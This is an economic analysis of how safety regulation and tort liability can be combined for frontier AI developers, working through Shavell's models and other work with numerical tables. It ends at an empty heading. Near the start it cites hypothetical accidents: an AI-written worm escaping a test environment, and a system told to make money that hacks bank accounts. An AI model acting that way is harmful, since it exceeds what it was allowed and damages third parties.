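# Combining safety regulation and legal liability for frontier AI: the economic analysis

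## Rules before harm and payment after it

Governments control dangerous activities mainly in two ways. Ex ante regulation sets requirements that a company must meet before or while it acts, whether or not anyone is harmed. For example, a factory must fit a smoke filter, and a builder must follow the fire code. Ex post liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, usually because a court orders it. Injured people sue for that payment under tort law. A government can use either method alone, or it can require a company to meet the regulatory standard and also hold it liable for harm, which is called joint use.

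Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, did much of the work comparing safety regulation with legal liability. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) traces the economics of liability to the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner in the early 1970s. Their arguments were mostly informal, and economists then put them into mathematical form. These scholars had drivers, polluters and drug makers in mind, but their reasoning also bears on frontier AI developers, the small group of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes hypothetical accidents involving such systems. In one of the hypothetical cases, researchers testing a new system prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In another,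 a user tells a system to make money and it hacks into bank accounts.

### Why a developer spends too little on safety

The basic model has three quantities. Care, x, is what a company spends, in money or delay, to make harm less likely or less severe. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises, but each further dollar buys a smaller reduction. The harm, if the accident happens, is h. Society as a whole pays for the care and also suffers the harm, so what it should want to minimise is

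x + p(x)h,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. The x that does this is first-best care. It is not the care that makes accidents impossible, since past some point another dollar of precaution prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI system that could cause one kind of accident, which would do $5 billion of harm. Suppose also that every $20 million the developer spends on care halves the probability of that accident.

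| Care, x | Probability, p(x) | Expected harm, p(x)h | Total, x + p(x)h |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | $200 million | $200 million |
| $20 million | 2% | $100 million | $120 million |
| $40 million | 1% | $50 million | $90 million |
| $60 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $85 million |
| $80 million | 0.25% | $12.5 million | $92.5 million |

Of these choices, spending $60 million on care is first-best. A developer that expected to bear the whole $5 billion harm would spend that much without being required to. If it instead bears only a quarter of the harm, through lost customers and damage to its own business, and strangers bear the rest, its private cost is $50 million with no care, $45 million with $20 million of care, and $52.5 million with $40 million of care. It therefore spends $20 million, which minimizes its own cost but makes the total cost to everyone $120 million instead of $85 million.

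Economists call the harm an activity does to strangers a negative externality. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this the core policy problem of frontier AI, because training and deploying these systems creates risks, some of them catastrophic, that the developers do not bear.

Liability closes the gap by making the company pay for harm, and it takes two main forms. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. The developer in the table then bears the costs in the right-hand column itself, so it spends $60 million on care. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if its care fell below the level a court judges reasonable. If the court sets that level at $60 million, a developer that meets it pays only for the care. One that stops at $40 million faces a further $50 million in expected damages, or $90 million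 in all, so the developer again chooses to spend $60 million. Shavell credits a 1973 article by John Brown with the general result that either rule produces first-best care when courts work perfectly and injurers can pay.

Negligence requires a court to establish more than strict liability does, however. Under strict liability, the court must establish what harm occurred and who caused it. Under negligence, it must also determine how much care the company should have taken and how much it did take. The standard cannot include precautions the court is unable to observe, so negligence gives the company no legal reason to spend money on them. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. A fair equivalent for an AI developer would be how seriously its staff take a worrying test result.

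Negligence is the default in American tort law, and van der Merwe and colleagues argue that it already applies to frontier developers. Courts reserve strict liability largely for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. They could conceivably add AI development to that category, but they are slow to expand it.

Compensatory damages equal the victim's loss. Courts may add punitive damages to punish or deter the injurer, but in the United States a plaintiff normally has to show malice or recklessness to get them. Punitive damages are very rare elsewhere, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*.

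Besides deciding how much care to take, a company decides how many systems to release, how widely, and how soon. Economists call this second choice the activity level, and negligence and strict liability affect it differently. For example, a developer might be considering one more system of the kind in the table, which would earn it $70 million before the cost of care. Under negligence, it spends $60 million on care, owes nothing if the accident happens, and releases the system for a gain of $10 million. Under strict liability, it also faces $25 million in expected damages, which brings its costs to $85 million, so it does not release the system. If the $70 million is the system's entire benefit to anyone, strict liability produces the better outcome. Shavell's general finding is that under negligence, injurers take the right care but engage in the activity too much, and that this excess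 matters more when the expected harm remaining after proper care is larger. Most safety regulation has the same weakness, because it prescribes precautions but does not limit the activity level.

A new AI system may bring large benefits that its developer never collects, so strict liability could stop releases that were worth making. Weil argues that governments should pay for such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than excuse developers from liability for the harm they cause. This is sound economics, provided governments actually pay the subsidies.

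### Four considerations

In 1977, Donald Wittman compared prior regulation with later liability as a choice between monitoring an activity's inputs (in traffic, the speed of the cars) and monitoring its outputs (the collisions). Later writers start from the four considerations in Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1983 working paper published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer might never be sued, and what each system costs to run.

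The case for liability is stronger where companies understand their own risks better than officials do. A liable company uses what it knows to decide how much care to take, while a regulator who knows less will demand too much of some companies and too little of others. Weil thinks this applies to AI, because the laboratories that train frontier systems are better placed than agencies to understand them. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so no agency could write a complete set of rules.

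But that second point weakens the first. If nobody knows how to make the systems safe, the developers are guessing at p(x) too, and a company that underestimates its risk will take too little care even when it expects to pay for every accident. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, allows for this in an extension where the regulator knows something about the danger that the companies do not. Courts are hardly better placed than agencies. The chapter *Regulation versus Litigation* notes that regulators tend to use experts to write their rules, while generalist judges and juries dominate litigation and hear from experts as witnesses. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds it disturbing that society relies so heavily on the developers to discover the risks. The developers probably do know more than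 anyone else about their own systems, but that advantage matters less if little is known about how to make them safe.

Companies' limited ability to pay for harm is a strong reason for regulation. A company can lose no more than it owns, and lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof when it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause. Shavell notes that even large firms are often judgment-proof. For frontier AI, van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to take proper care against harms larger than its capitalisation. Weil accepts this for compensatory damages, and adds that a bad enough catastrophe might leave no working court to award them. He would compensate for this by using punitive damages in smaller cases. A safety requirement that a company must meet before it acts does not depend on how much the company could pay in damages.

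An injurer may also escape suit because victims cannot trace the harm to it or because each has lost too little to bother suing. This reduces care much as a shortage of assets does. If the developer in the table had only an even chance of having to pay after an accident, it would count half the expected harm and stop spending on care at $40 million. An AI developer's chance of escaping suit depends on the accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that someone whose bank login was stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved, and that even a victim who does may face a chain of firms that modified or resold the system. Weil expects AI harms to be more concentrated and easier to trace than those of climate change, which is plausible for a worm that comes from a known laboratory but much less so for ten thousand small frauds. He concedes that some harms have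 no possible defendant. If one company publishes its system, rivals learn from it, and a third company then rushes out a dangerous one, nobody could successfully sue the first.

Administrative cost, the last of the four, tends to favour liability for rare accidents, since courts and lawyers cost nothing until harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year. Shavell makes an exception for rules that are cheap to check, such as one setting the height of a smokestack. With AI, an official can easily confirm that a developer ran a required test, but judging whether the test was any good takes scarce and expensive people. Administrative cost probably matters least of the four, though, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to inspect and the sums at stake are large. Delay may be a bigger drawback of lawsuits than their expense. A tort claim can take years or even decades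 to reach final judgment, and the great majority settle first, so other developers get no ruling to learn from.

Shavell thought that existing practice broadly followed these considerations: societies left the typical tort mainly to lawsuits and regulated serious hazards to health and the environment directly. A single frontier AI system could pose both kinds of risk. It might damage one customer's files, which looks like an ordinary tort, and it might also help someone build a biological weapon. This partly explains why people who agree on most of the facts disagree about the remedy. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who stress the limits of lawsuits against very large harms, would choose regulation if they had to pick one. Weil, who stresses what agencies do not know, would rely mainly on liability and use regulation to fill gaps. For catastrophes, van der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger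 argument, at least until courts or legislatures adopt something like Weil's punitive damages, because a company's private knowledge of a risk does not help if the company has no reason to act on it. Liability is still worth keeping where it works, and in Shavell's formal model, using both tools is generally better than using either alone. The United States has hardly faced this choice yet. Ramakrishnan calls the present ex ante regulation of these systems "anemic" and says that the common law of torts will largely govern them until that changes.

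### What it means to approve a level of risk

Instead of listing precautions, a government can approve a risk level, accepting some probability of a defined harm from a developer's activity. The risk has to be defined fairly exactly. For a "1% risk of disaster", the government must specify what counts as a disaster, over what period, and whether the 1% applies to each system or to the whole company. A developer that releases five systems, each with an independent 1% chance of causing the accident, has nearly a 5% chance of causing at least one. A limit on each system therefore controls how much care the company takes with each one, but not how many it releases (its activity level).

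Reading the table backwards gives the amount of care that an approved probability requires. If the government approves 1%, the developer must spend $40 million; if it approves 0.5%, $60 million. For an approved probability r, the required care is the x at which p(x) = r. Companies whose systems are more dangerous to begin with must spend more to reach the same probability. A developer that starts at 8% instead of 4% needs $60 million of care to get down to 1%.

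This analysis assumes that somebody knows p(x), but rare accidents provide little data for estimating it. If a developer released ten systems with no care, each with the 4% chance of an accident shown in the table, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none of them had an accident. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a company has met its approved level of care. The regulator has to rely on tests, expert judgement and the developer's own account of its safety measures, so the developer again has an information advantage.

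The approved level may also not be the first-best one. A government may choose a figure because the public will tolerate it, other industries use it, or the companies lobbied for it. Suppose it approves 1%. The developer spends $40 million to comply. Its residual risk, the probability of harm that remains after it has taken its chosen care, is exactly 1%, and the expected harm is still $50 million. Spending another $20 million on care would be worthwhile because it would halve the expected harm, but the approval does not require it. Liability might lead the developer to spend it, unless the law includes a compliance defence, a rule that meeting regulatory requirements bars or reduces liability. The central question is whether keeping developers liable after a government has approved a level of risk makes them invest more in safety than the approved level alone would.

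## A uniform standard with liability on top

The standard economic model of using regulation and liability together comes from Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), first circulated as a 1983 working paper. In the model, companies differ in how much harm they could do. Each company knows its own potential for harm, but the regulator knows only how that potential varies across companies, so it has to set one rule for all of them. Shavell analyzes liability alone, regulation alone, and the two combined.

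### Each tool alone

The companies in the model differ only in the harm h, which ranges from a to b. They have the same accident probability p(x), assets y, and chance q of being sued after an accident. A uniform standard that requires spending s on care therefore also sets an approved risk level of p(s) for every company.

First-best care minimises x + p(x)h. A company reaches it by spending until

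1 = −p′(x)h,

where −p′(x) is the fall in the accident probability that one more dollar buys. At that point the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. When h is larger, the same fall in probability is worth more, so first-best care rises with h. Call it X(h).

Under strict liability, a company does not face the whole of h. It pays only if someone sues, and it can pay no more than it owns, so it minimises

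x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

After an accident, the company expects to pay q × min(h, y), the chance of being sued times the smaller of the harm and its assets. It chooses care as society would, but with this expected payout in place of the harm, so its care is X(q × min(h, y)). For example, a company that could do $100,000 of harm, has $60,000 in assets and faces a 50% chance of being sued takes the care that would be first-best for a harm of $30,000. Its care is first-best for the actual harm only if it is certain to be sued and its assets cover the harm.

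Care under liability still rises with h, but only until h reaches y. Beyond that point, a company that could cause harm worth twice its assets takes the same care as one that could cause harm worth a hundred times its assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, cites strong evidence of this judgment-proof effect from studies of environmental liability.

Under regulation alone, every company must spend s on care, whatever its assets or its chance of being sued. The regulator minimises s + p(s)E(h), where E(h) is the average harm, so the best standard is X(E(h)). This is the right amount of care for a company of average danger, but less dangerous companies spend too much and more dangerous ones too little.

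Which tool is better depends on the size of these errors. Regulation is better if q or y is low enough, or if the companies are so alike that one standard nearly fits them all; otherwise, liability is better. Shavell contrasts this with Martin Weitzman's 1974 comparison of pollution limits and pollution taxes, in which neither tool has a natural advantage in information. An official has to set a tax before the harm occurs and can get the amount wrong, while a court sets damages afterwards, when it can measure the harm. So the only problem with liability in this model is that companies expect to pay too little.

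### Both together

When regulation and liability are used together, a company spends the larger of the standard s and X(expected payout) on care. Liability raises its care above the standard only if its expected payout exceeds the harm for which that standard would be first-best. If the regulator keeps the standard that is best under regulation alone, X(E(h)), liability raises care only at companies whose expected payout exceeds the average harm.

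The regulator can usually do better by lowering the standard. When regulation works alone, cutting the standard by a dollar cuts every company's care by a dollar. With liability in place, the same cut affects only the less dangerous companies, since fear of lawsuits already makes the others spend more than the standard requires. The regulator can therefore fit the standard to the companies that it actually binds. The best joint standard satisfies

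1 = −p′(s) × (average harm among the companies that the standard binds).

This condition has the same form as the first-best condition, but it uses the average harm of the companies bound by the standard. These are the less dangerous companies, so their average harm is below E(h) and the standard is lower than one based on E(h). Shavell describes liability as partly making up for the lower standard.

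The best joint standard lies between X(a), the right level of care for the safest company, and X(E(h)). It should be above X(a) because a small increase from that level adds almost nothing to the safest company's total cost, which is flat around its optimum. The increase also makes slightly more dangerous companies take more care, and they take too little under liability alone.

All this holds only if liability leads some companies to exceed the standard. If q or y is very low, none do, and the threat of suit changes nobody's behaviour. Lowering the standard would then reduce everyone's care, just as under regulation alone, so the regulator should leave it at X(E(h)). At the other extreme, if suit is certain and every company can pay in full, liability alone produces first-best care and the standard is unnecessary. Between these extremes, using both works better than using either alone.

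Shavell shows that it is sufficient for the standard to fall that the most dangerous company would spend more than X(E(h)) under liability alone. This means that the highest expected payout in the group exceeds the average harm.

### The example in dollars

In Shavell's numerical example, the harm a company could cause, h, ranges from $10,000 to $100,000 in steps of $1,000, with equal numbers of companies at each step. If a company spends x dollars on care, the probability of an accident is p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so each additional $6.93 of care halves it. First-best care is 10 × ln(0.1h), which is $69.08 for the company with the least potential harm and only a third more, $92.10, for the company with ten times as much.

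The average harm is $55,000, so the best standard under regulation alone is $86.12, which allows an accident probability of about 1 in 5,500. Shavell combines this standard with three strengths of liability. Averaging x + p(x)h over all the companies gives the total costs in the last two columns.

| Assets, chance of suit | Most care liability induces | Best joint standard | Companies the standard binds | Average total cost, liability alone | Average total cost, joint use |
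|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000, 90% | $88.82 | $70 | Harm below about $13,000 | $94.73 | $94.73 |
| $70,000, 65% | $84.23 | $76 | Harm below about $31,000 | $96.17 | $96.04 |
| $60,000, 50% | $80.06 | $86.12 | All | $99.44 | $96.13 |

For comparison, regulation alone costs $96.13 on average, and first-best care would cost $94.62.

As liability weakens, the standard binds more companies. With $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of suit, it binds only a few of the safest companies. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of suit, liability alone would lead even the most dangerous company to spend only $80.06, less than the standard requires, so the result is the same as under regulation alone.

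With at most $70,000 to pay and a 65% chance of having to pay it, the highest expected payout is $45,500. That is below the average harm of $55,000, so Shavell's sufficient condition fails. The best joint standard still drops to $76, so the condition is stricter than it needs to be. Shavell also reports that liability alone beats regulation alone here, but his formula puts liability four cents behind, practically a tie.

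It is possible to work out how strong liability has to be in this example. The company at the upper edge of the bound group takes the same care under liability as the standard demands. Liability makes it act as if the harm were q × h, and the standard is right for the group's average harm, so the two must be equal. With harms spread evenly from a upward, the average is (a + h)/2. Setting q × h = (a + h)/2 gives

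h = a / (2q − 1).

The edge of the group is therefore $12,500 when the chance of suit is 90%, and about $33,000 when it is 65%, close to Shavell's rounded figures. At 50% there is no solution, because the average harm in the bound group always exceeds the marginal company's expected payout. It is then always worth raising the standard until it binds every company. In this example, adding liability to the best standard has no benefit when the chance of suit is 50% or less, however rich the companies are.

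That threshold depends on harms being evenly spread. If most AI systems are nearly harmless and a few are very dangerous, the average harm in the bound group is further below the group's maximum, and a lower chance of suit could be enough. But the few dangerous systems are also the most likely to do more harm than their developers can pay for, and beyond that point developers pay no more for greater harm.

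The gains from joint use in the table are small. With $80,000 and 90%, adding the standard to liability saves about a tenth of a cent per company. With $70,000 and 65%, joint use saves 13 cents compared with liability alone and 8 cents compared with regulation alone. The gains are small partly because the right amount of care hardly varies between companies in the example, so one standard fits them all fairly well. Shavell's propositions show that joint use is better, but not that it is much better, and his example suggests that a government with one well-chosen tool may gain little by adding the other.

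### When only the regulator knows part of the risk

In the basic model, each company knows everything about its own danger. An extension relaxes this assumption by splitting the harm into two parts, h = h₁ + h₂. Each company knows its own h₁, but only the regulator knows h₂, which is the same for all companies. In a plausible AI case, an agency has learned from secret intelligence how close some group is to building a biological weapon. Each developer would know how much its own system could help such a group, but not how dangerous the group already was.

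A company in this position bases its care on its estimate of h₂. If the true figure is higher, the company underestimates the risk, which reduces its care further, on top of the effect of limited assets and the chance that it won't be sued. If the true figure is lower, the company overestimates the risk, which may roughly offset that effect.

Shavell illustrates this with companies that have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit. The part they know is spread evenly between $0 and $90,000. The part only the regulator knows is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000, so the companies expect $10,000. Under regulation alone, the standards would be $84.12, $86.12 and $87.80 for those three values, and in this example regulation alone does worse than liability alone.

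Under joint use, the best standard depends much more on what the regulator knows. If h₂ is $10,000, as the companies expect, the best standard is $70, the same as in the basic example. If h₂ is $20,000, the standard rises to $81 and binds the almost one-third of companies whose own part of the harm is below roughly $27,500. If h₂ is zero, the companies are already taking more care than the risk warrants, and the best standard is zero.

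A standard is most useful where the regulator knows about a danger that developers underestimate, even if those developers are rich and easy to sue. This argument for regulation is different from the one about developers that cannot pay damages, and it does not apply where the regulator and the developers are equally ignorant.

The extension probably overstates how much of the correction the standard has to make by itself. Shavell assumes that the regulator does not tell the companies what it knows, because some technical information is hard to convey. But a company that sees a standard of $81 instead of $70 could infer that the regulator has evidence of a higher risk. It would then raise its own estimate of the risk and take more care because of liability, so the regulator could set a lower standard.

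### Strict liability or negligence

The model uses strict liability. Shavell says in a footnote that negligence would leave the character of the results essentially unchanged, but his example suggests that the choice between the two rules matters more than he says.

Under negligence, if the court requires first-best care, a company compares the cost of that care with the lowest cost it could expect if it took less care and risked a lawsuit. With Shavell's accident probability, it complies whenever its expected payout is at least about 37% of the harm. If companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and 65%, they all comply, so negligence alone produces first-best care and regulation can't improve on it. At $60,000 and 50%, companies with harms up to about $81,500 comply, and the more dangerous ones take less care than the court requires.

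Under negligence, unlike under strict liability, a regulatory standard set below first-best care can lead these dangerous companies to take first-best care. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007), in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, show that under negligence a company often has two sensible options: take first-best care and owe nothing, or take far too little and risk a suit. A slightly careless company pays for most of the care and still owes damages. A regulatory standard that rules out very low care can therefore make first-best care the company's better option.

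For example, a company in the $60,000 and 50% case that could do $90,000 of harm would have to spend $91.05 on first-best care. Without regulation, it spends only $80.06, because adding the $10 it expects to pay in damages brings its total to $90.06, which is less than first-best care would cost. If a standard requires it to spend at least $86.12, spending only that minimum would cost $91.58 with expected damages included, so it spends $91.05 on first-best care instead. Any standard between about $85 and $91 would have the same effect, so the regulator does not need to know the exact first-best level. If the same liability were strict, it would add nothing to the standard.

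This is a better result for joint use than anything in Shavell's table, but it requires courts to know the right care for each company and companies to predict what courts will require. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci also note that the sharp drop in a company's costs at full care disappears if courts award damages only for harm that proper care would have prevented. Even experts disagree about adequate precautions for frontier AI, so a court could hardly identify first-best care to within a few percent.

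Under strict liability, the same mechanism can work if care makes accidents smaller as well as rarer. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci give the example of a ship, where radar makes a wreck less likely and lifeboats reduce the deaths if one happens. A company that expects to lose everything it owns in any serious accident gains nothing from making the accident smaller, so it buys no lifeboats. If its assets are large enough, the regulator can require only lifeboats and rely on liability to make the company install radar. For an AI developer, the equivalent of lifeboats might be the ability to shut down every copy of a system quickly. That would help while the system ran on the company's own servers, but not once outsiders held copies of the model. It also would not restore the incentive from liability if the remaining harm still exceeded the company's assets.

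### Enforcement, administrative costs and lobbying

Shavell assumes that the regulator makes every company obey. He argues that occasional evasion would not change the analysis in an essential way, and De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci find that liability can make enforcement cheaper. A company that spends x when the rule requires r saves r − x, so under regulation alone the expected fine must be at least that large to deter it. If the company also expects to pay damages of p(x) × y for its negligence, the expected fine can be smaller by that amount. This assumes that the company has assets worth suing for and that victims sue. It would therefore be a mistake for a regulator to rely on the courts and relax its inspections of a company with few assets.

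A harder problem is care that the regulator cannot see, such as how hard an AI developer's staff look for failures. In the model, care is a single sum of money that an official can check. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci cite 1997 work by Trebilcock and Winter in which regulation covers the precautions that are easy to observe and liability covers the rest. Liability, at least if it is strict, is then useful even when the standard is exactly right for everything it covers.

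*On the optimal use of ex ante regulation and ex post liability* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2004) replaces the assumed single standard with a menu of contracts, each combining a required level of care with rewards and penalties. The firm's choice reveals how much harm it could do, and a court can discover the true amount after an accident. This arrangement reaches the social optimum if the regulator can verify care, but some inefficiency remains if it cannot. For frontier AI, verifying care is likely to be a bigger problem than tailoring the rules to each firm, since a government could plausibly negotiate with each of a handful of developers more easily than with thousands of firms in another industry.

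The model also leaves out administrative costs, though Shavell gives some figures for them. In his example, the average chance of an accident under liability is about 0.0003. If each accident costs $200 to process through lawyers, settlements and occasional trials, running the liability system costs about six cents per company (his footnote gives 18 cents, apparently a slip). Regulation would be cheaper to run only if checking a company cost less than that.

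These sums are large compared with the gains from joint use. If a company has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, adding a standard to liability would not be worthwhile if checking compliance cost even one cent per company. With $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance, adding liability to regulation saves eight cents, and legal costs of $200 per lawsuit would take up about half of that. When the gains are this small, the choice between one tool and two can depend on running costs, though that is unlikely with frontier AI, where far more is at stake.

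Lobbying matters more, because it affects the standard itself. In Shavell's model, the regulator chooses the standard that minimises total cost. He acknowledges that interest groups influence real choices, but treats this as one reason among many why theory and practice fit only roughly. As the model would lead us to expect, many risky activities are subject to both regulation and liability, meeting the regulations does not generally protect a company from suit, and people regard regulatory requirements as minimal. Shavell finds this encouraging. But we would also expect low standards if the regulated companies had helped to write them, so low standards are weak evidence that governments have followed the model's logic.

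Liability is far more valuable when the standard is too low. If lobbying lowered the standard in the example from $86.12 to $70, the average total cost under regulation alone would rise from $96.13 to about $120. Adding the weakest liability in the table, with $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of suit, would lower it to about $99, although the same liability adds nothing when the regulator has chosen the best standard. With $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of suit, any standard from zero to $86.12 keeps the average total cost within 30 cents of its minimum.

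The result that weak liability adds nothing therefore depends on the standard being right. The risk level approved for AI developers will probably come from negotiation and guesswork, and where it is too lax, even fairly weak liability could help considerably. The same figures also show that it is risky to lower a standard and rely on liability to make up the difference. A regulator that set the standard at $70, believing that companies had $80,000 and faced a 90% chance of being sued, would end up with a cost of about $99 if the true figures were $60,000 and 50%, and about $120 if liability did not work at all. Leaving the standard at $86.12 would have kept the cost at $96.13 in both cases.

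Liability cannot correct a standard that is set too high, because the threat of a lawsuit gives a company no reason to spend less than the law requires. A standard of $100 would therefore cost $102.50 on average with or without liability.

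## When companies cannot predict what a court will call careful

Shavell's case for using regulation and liability together depends on some companies escaping lawsuits or being unable to pay damages. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give another reason, which applies even to a rich company that is certain to be sued. Under negligence, a company has to choose its level of care before an accident, but the court announces how much care was reasonable only afterward. The article shows that this uncertainty can lead companies to take too little care or too much. A regulatory minimum helps if they would take too little, but makes matters worse if they would already take too much.

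### Two gains from an extra dollar of care

Let C(x) be the cost of taking care x, and A(x) the expected harm. The company doesn't know what standard the court will apply, but it has some idea of the likely range. R(x) is the chance that the standard will turn out to be above x, in which case the company pays for the whole harm. It therefore minimises

C(x) + A(x)R(x).

An extra dollar of care reduces this sum in two ways. First, it lowers the expected harm, which saves the company −A′(x)R(x), the reduction in harm multiplied by the chance that the company has to pay for it. Kolstad and colleagues call this the injury effect. Second, it lowers the chance that the court will find the company negligent. This liability effect is A(x)q(x), where q(x) is the probability density of the court's standard at x, roughly the chance that the extra dollar changes the verdict.

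From society's point of view, the injury effect is too small because the company ignores harm it doesn't expect to be held liable for, and this leads to too little care. The liability effect shouldn't count at all, because a company that escapes a finding of negligence only shifts the loss to the victim, so counting it leads to too much care.

Whether a company takes too much or too little care depends mainly on how unpredictable the court is. If the company can predict the standard to within a narrow range, a little extra care greatly improves its chances in court, so it goes beyond first-best care to be safe. If the standard could be almost anything, a little extra care hardly changes those chances, so the company doesn't pay for it.

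### An example with three degrees of uncertainty

Suppose that the cost of care is C(x) = x and the expected harm is A(x) = 100e^(−x), both in millions of dollars. With no care, the expected harm is $100 million, and each further $0.69 million of care halves it. First-best care is ln 100, or $4.61 million, which leaves an expected harm of $1 million. Suppose also that the company believes the court's standard follows a normal distribution centred on $4.61 million. Under this belief, courts are right on average, but a company that takes first-best care still has an even chance of losing in court.

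At that point, another dollar of care prevents a dollar of expected harm. The company would have paid half of that dollar, so the injury effect is 50 cents. The liability effect depends on the standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of the court's standard | Injury effect | Liability effect | Total gain from one more dollar | Care the company chooses | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 million | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 | $4.79 million | $0.83 million |
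| About $0.8 million | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $4.61 million | $1.00 million |
| $2 million | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.70 | $4.32 million | $1.33 million |

With a standard deviation of $0.4 million, the extra dollar is worth $1.50 to the company, so it keeps spending past the first-best level. With a standard deviation of $2 million, the extra dollar is worth 70 cents, so the company stops before reaching that level. The switch from overspending to underspending happens at a standard deviation of about $0.8 million.

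The waste in this example is small. Care and harm together cost $5.61 million at the first-best level, $5.62 million in the narrow case and $5.65 million in the wide one. However erratic the courts are, a company below first-best care has at least an even chance of losing, so it always spends at least ln 50, or $3.91 million, on care, and the expected harm never exceeds $2 million.

That protection disappears if the company expects courts to be lenient on average. Suppose it expects a standard centred on $3 million, with a standard deviation of $0.4 million. It then spends $3.61 million, well above what it thinks courts will probably require, but the expected harm is still $2.70 million. The loss compared with first-best care is about sixteen times the loss in the wide case. Kolstad and colleagues prove that a large enough bias of this kind always produces too little care. They consider this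 result less significant than the one about spread, but it may well be more important for policy.

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a Federal Trade Commission working paper by Calfee and Craswell (1985), had already described both effects and shown that the liability effect depends on how courts calculate damages. The effect exists because a company that falls slightly short of the required care pays for the entire harm. If it pays only for the additional harm its shortfall caused, a small shortfall costs it almost nothing, the liability effect vanishes, and any uncertainty leads to too little care. Courts tend to limit damages to the additional harm when they can tell what would have happened with proper care, but they sometimes award damages for the entire harm when care changes only the probability of an accident.

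This uncertainty complicates the standard advice to multiply damages by one over the chance of having to pay. In the example, that chance is one half at first-best care, so the usual multiplier would be 2. But Calfee and Craswell show that when companies pay full damages, the right multiplier is smaller. In the example it is 1.43 in the wide case and 0.67 in the narrow one, where courts would have to cut damages to stop companies from being too careful. They also show that risk-averse companies lean further towards excessive care, since they will pay extra to avoid a bad verdict. These problems don't arise under strict liability, because the court doesn't judge the company's care.

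### Adding a regulatory minimum

Suppose a regulator sets a minimum level of care, s, and enforces it perfectly. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci note that American courts mostly treat the breach of a safety rule as negligence in itself, so the company can rule out any court standard below s, but it cannot assume that s will be enough. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the company then raises the probability of each remaining standard by the same proportion. Its chance of losing with care x rises from R(x) to R(x)/R(s), and the company takes more care.

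A higher minimum always has this effect, including where the company's care was already excessive. The best minimum is the one that makes the company choose first-best care, x*. It satisfies

R(s) = R(x*) + A(x*)q(x*)/C′(x*).

The right-hand side exceeds R(x*), so s must be lower than x*. In the wide case, R(s) must be 0.70, which gives a minimum of $3.56 million. In the narrow case, the right-hand side is 1.5. R(s) is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so it is best to set no minimum.

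The next table compares several minimums, with all amounts in millions of dollars. "Wide" and "narrow" refer to the standard deviations of 2 and 0.4 used above, and total cost is care plus expected harm.

| Minimum | Total cost, regulation alone | Care with liability, wide | Total cost, wide | Care with liability, narrow | Total cost, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 | 4.32 | 5.65 | 4.79 | 5.62 |
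| 2.00 | 15.53 | 4.40 | 5.63 | 4.79 | 5.62 |
| 3.56 | 6.40 | 4.61 | 5.61 | 4.80 | 5.62 |
| 4.61 | 5.61 | 4.86 | 5.64 | 5.01 | 5.68 |

*On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Schmitz, 2000) raises an objection that the last row illustrates. In this model, a regulator can achieve first-best care by requiring it, without any liability. Adding uncertain lawsuits to a perfect standard only raises costs, from $5.61 million to $5.64 million or $5.68 million. So the model does not explain why a government should keep liability.

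Schmitz is right about the model, in which every company is alike and the regulator knows first-best care exactly. The other rows are more useful in practice. If the regulator mistakenly set the minimum at $2 million and companies faced no lawsuits, the expected harm would be $13.5 million. If the company also faced a negligence rule, even a very unpredictable one, it would spend $4.40 million, more than twice the minimum, and the expected harm would be $1.2 million.

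A more awkward problem is that the remaining results depend, as Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge, on how the company is assumed to revise its beliefs. If a judge would have been satisfied with $2 million of care before the regulator required $3.56 million, the natural guess is that this judge will now ask for $3.56 million and no more. A company already spending $4.32 million would then be as safe in that courtroom as before, so the minimum wouldn't affect its behaviour. Only a minimum above $4.32 million would raise its care, and the best one would be $4.61 million, the first-best level. The finding that the minimum should be lower would no longer hold, and a moderate minimum would no longer do damage in the narrow case.

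The original assumption makes more sense if people learn something from the minimum. A developer that sees a regulator demand a costly precaution may conclude that the danger is worse than it thought, and that courts will think so too. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci mention Burrows's 1999 work on regulatory standards as signals of what courts will require. How far a minimum raises care above the required level therefore depends on how much courts and companies learn from it. They would learn little from a figure that everyone knows is a political compromise.

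### A gap in the proof

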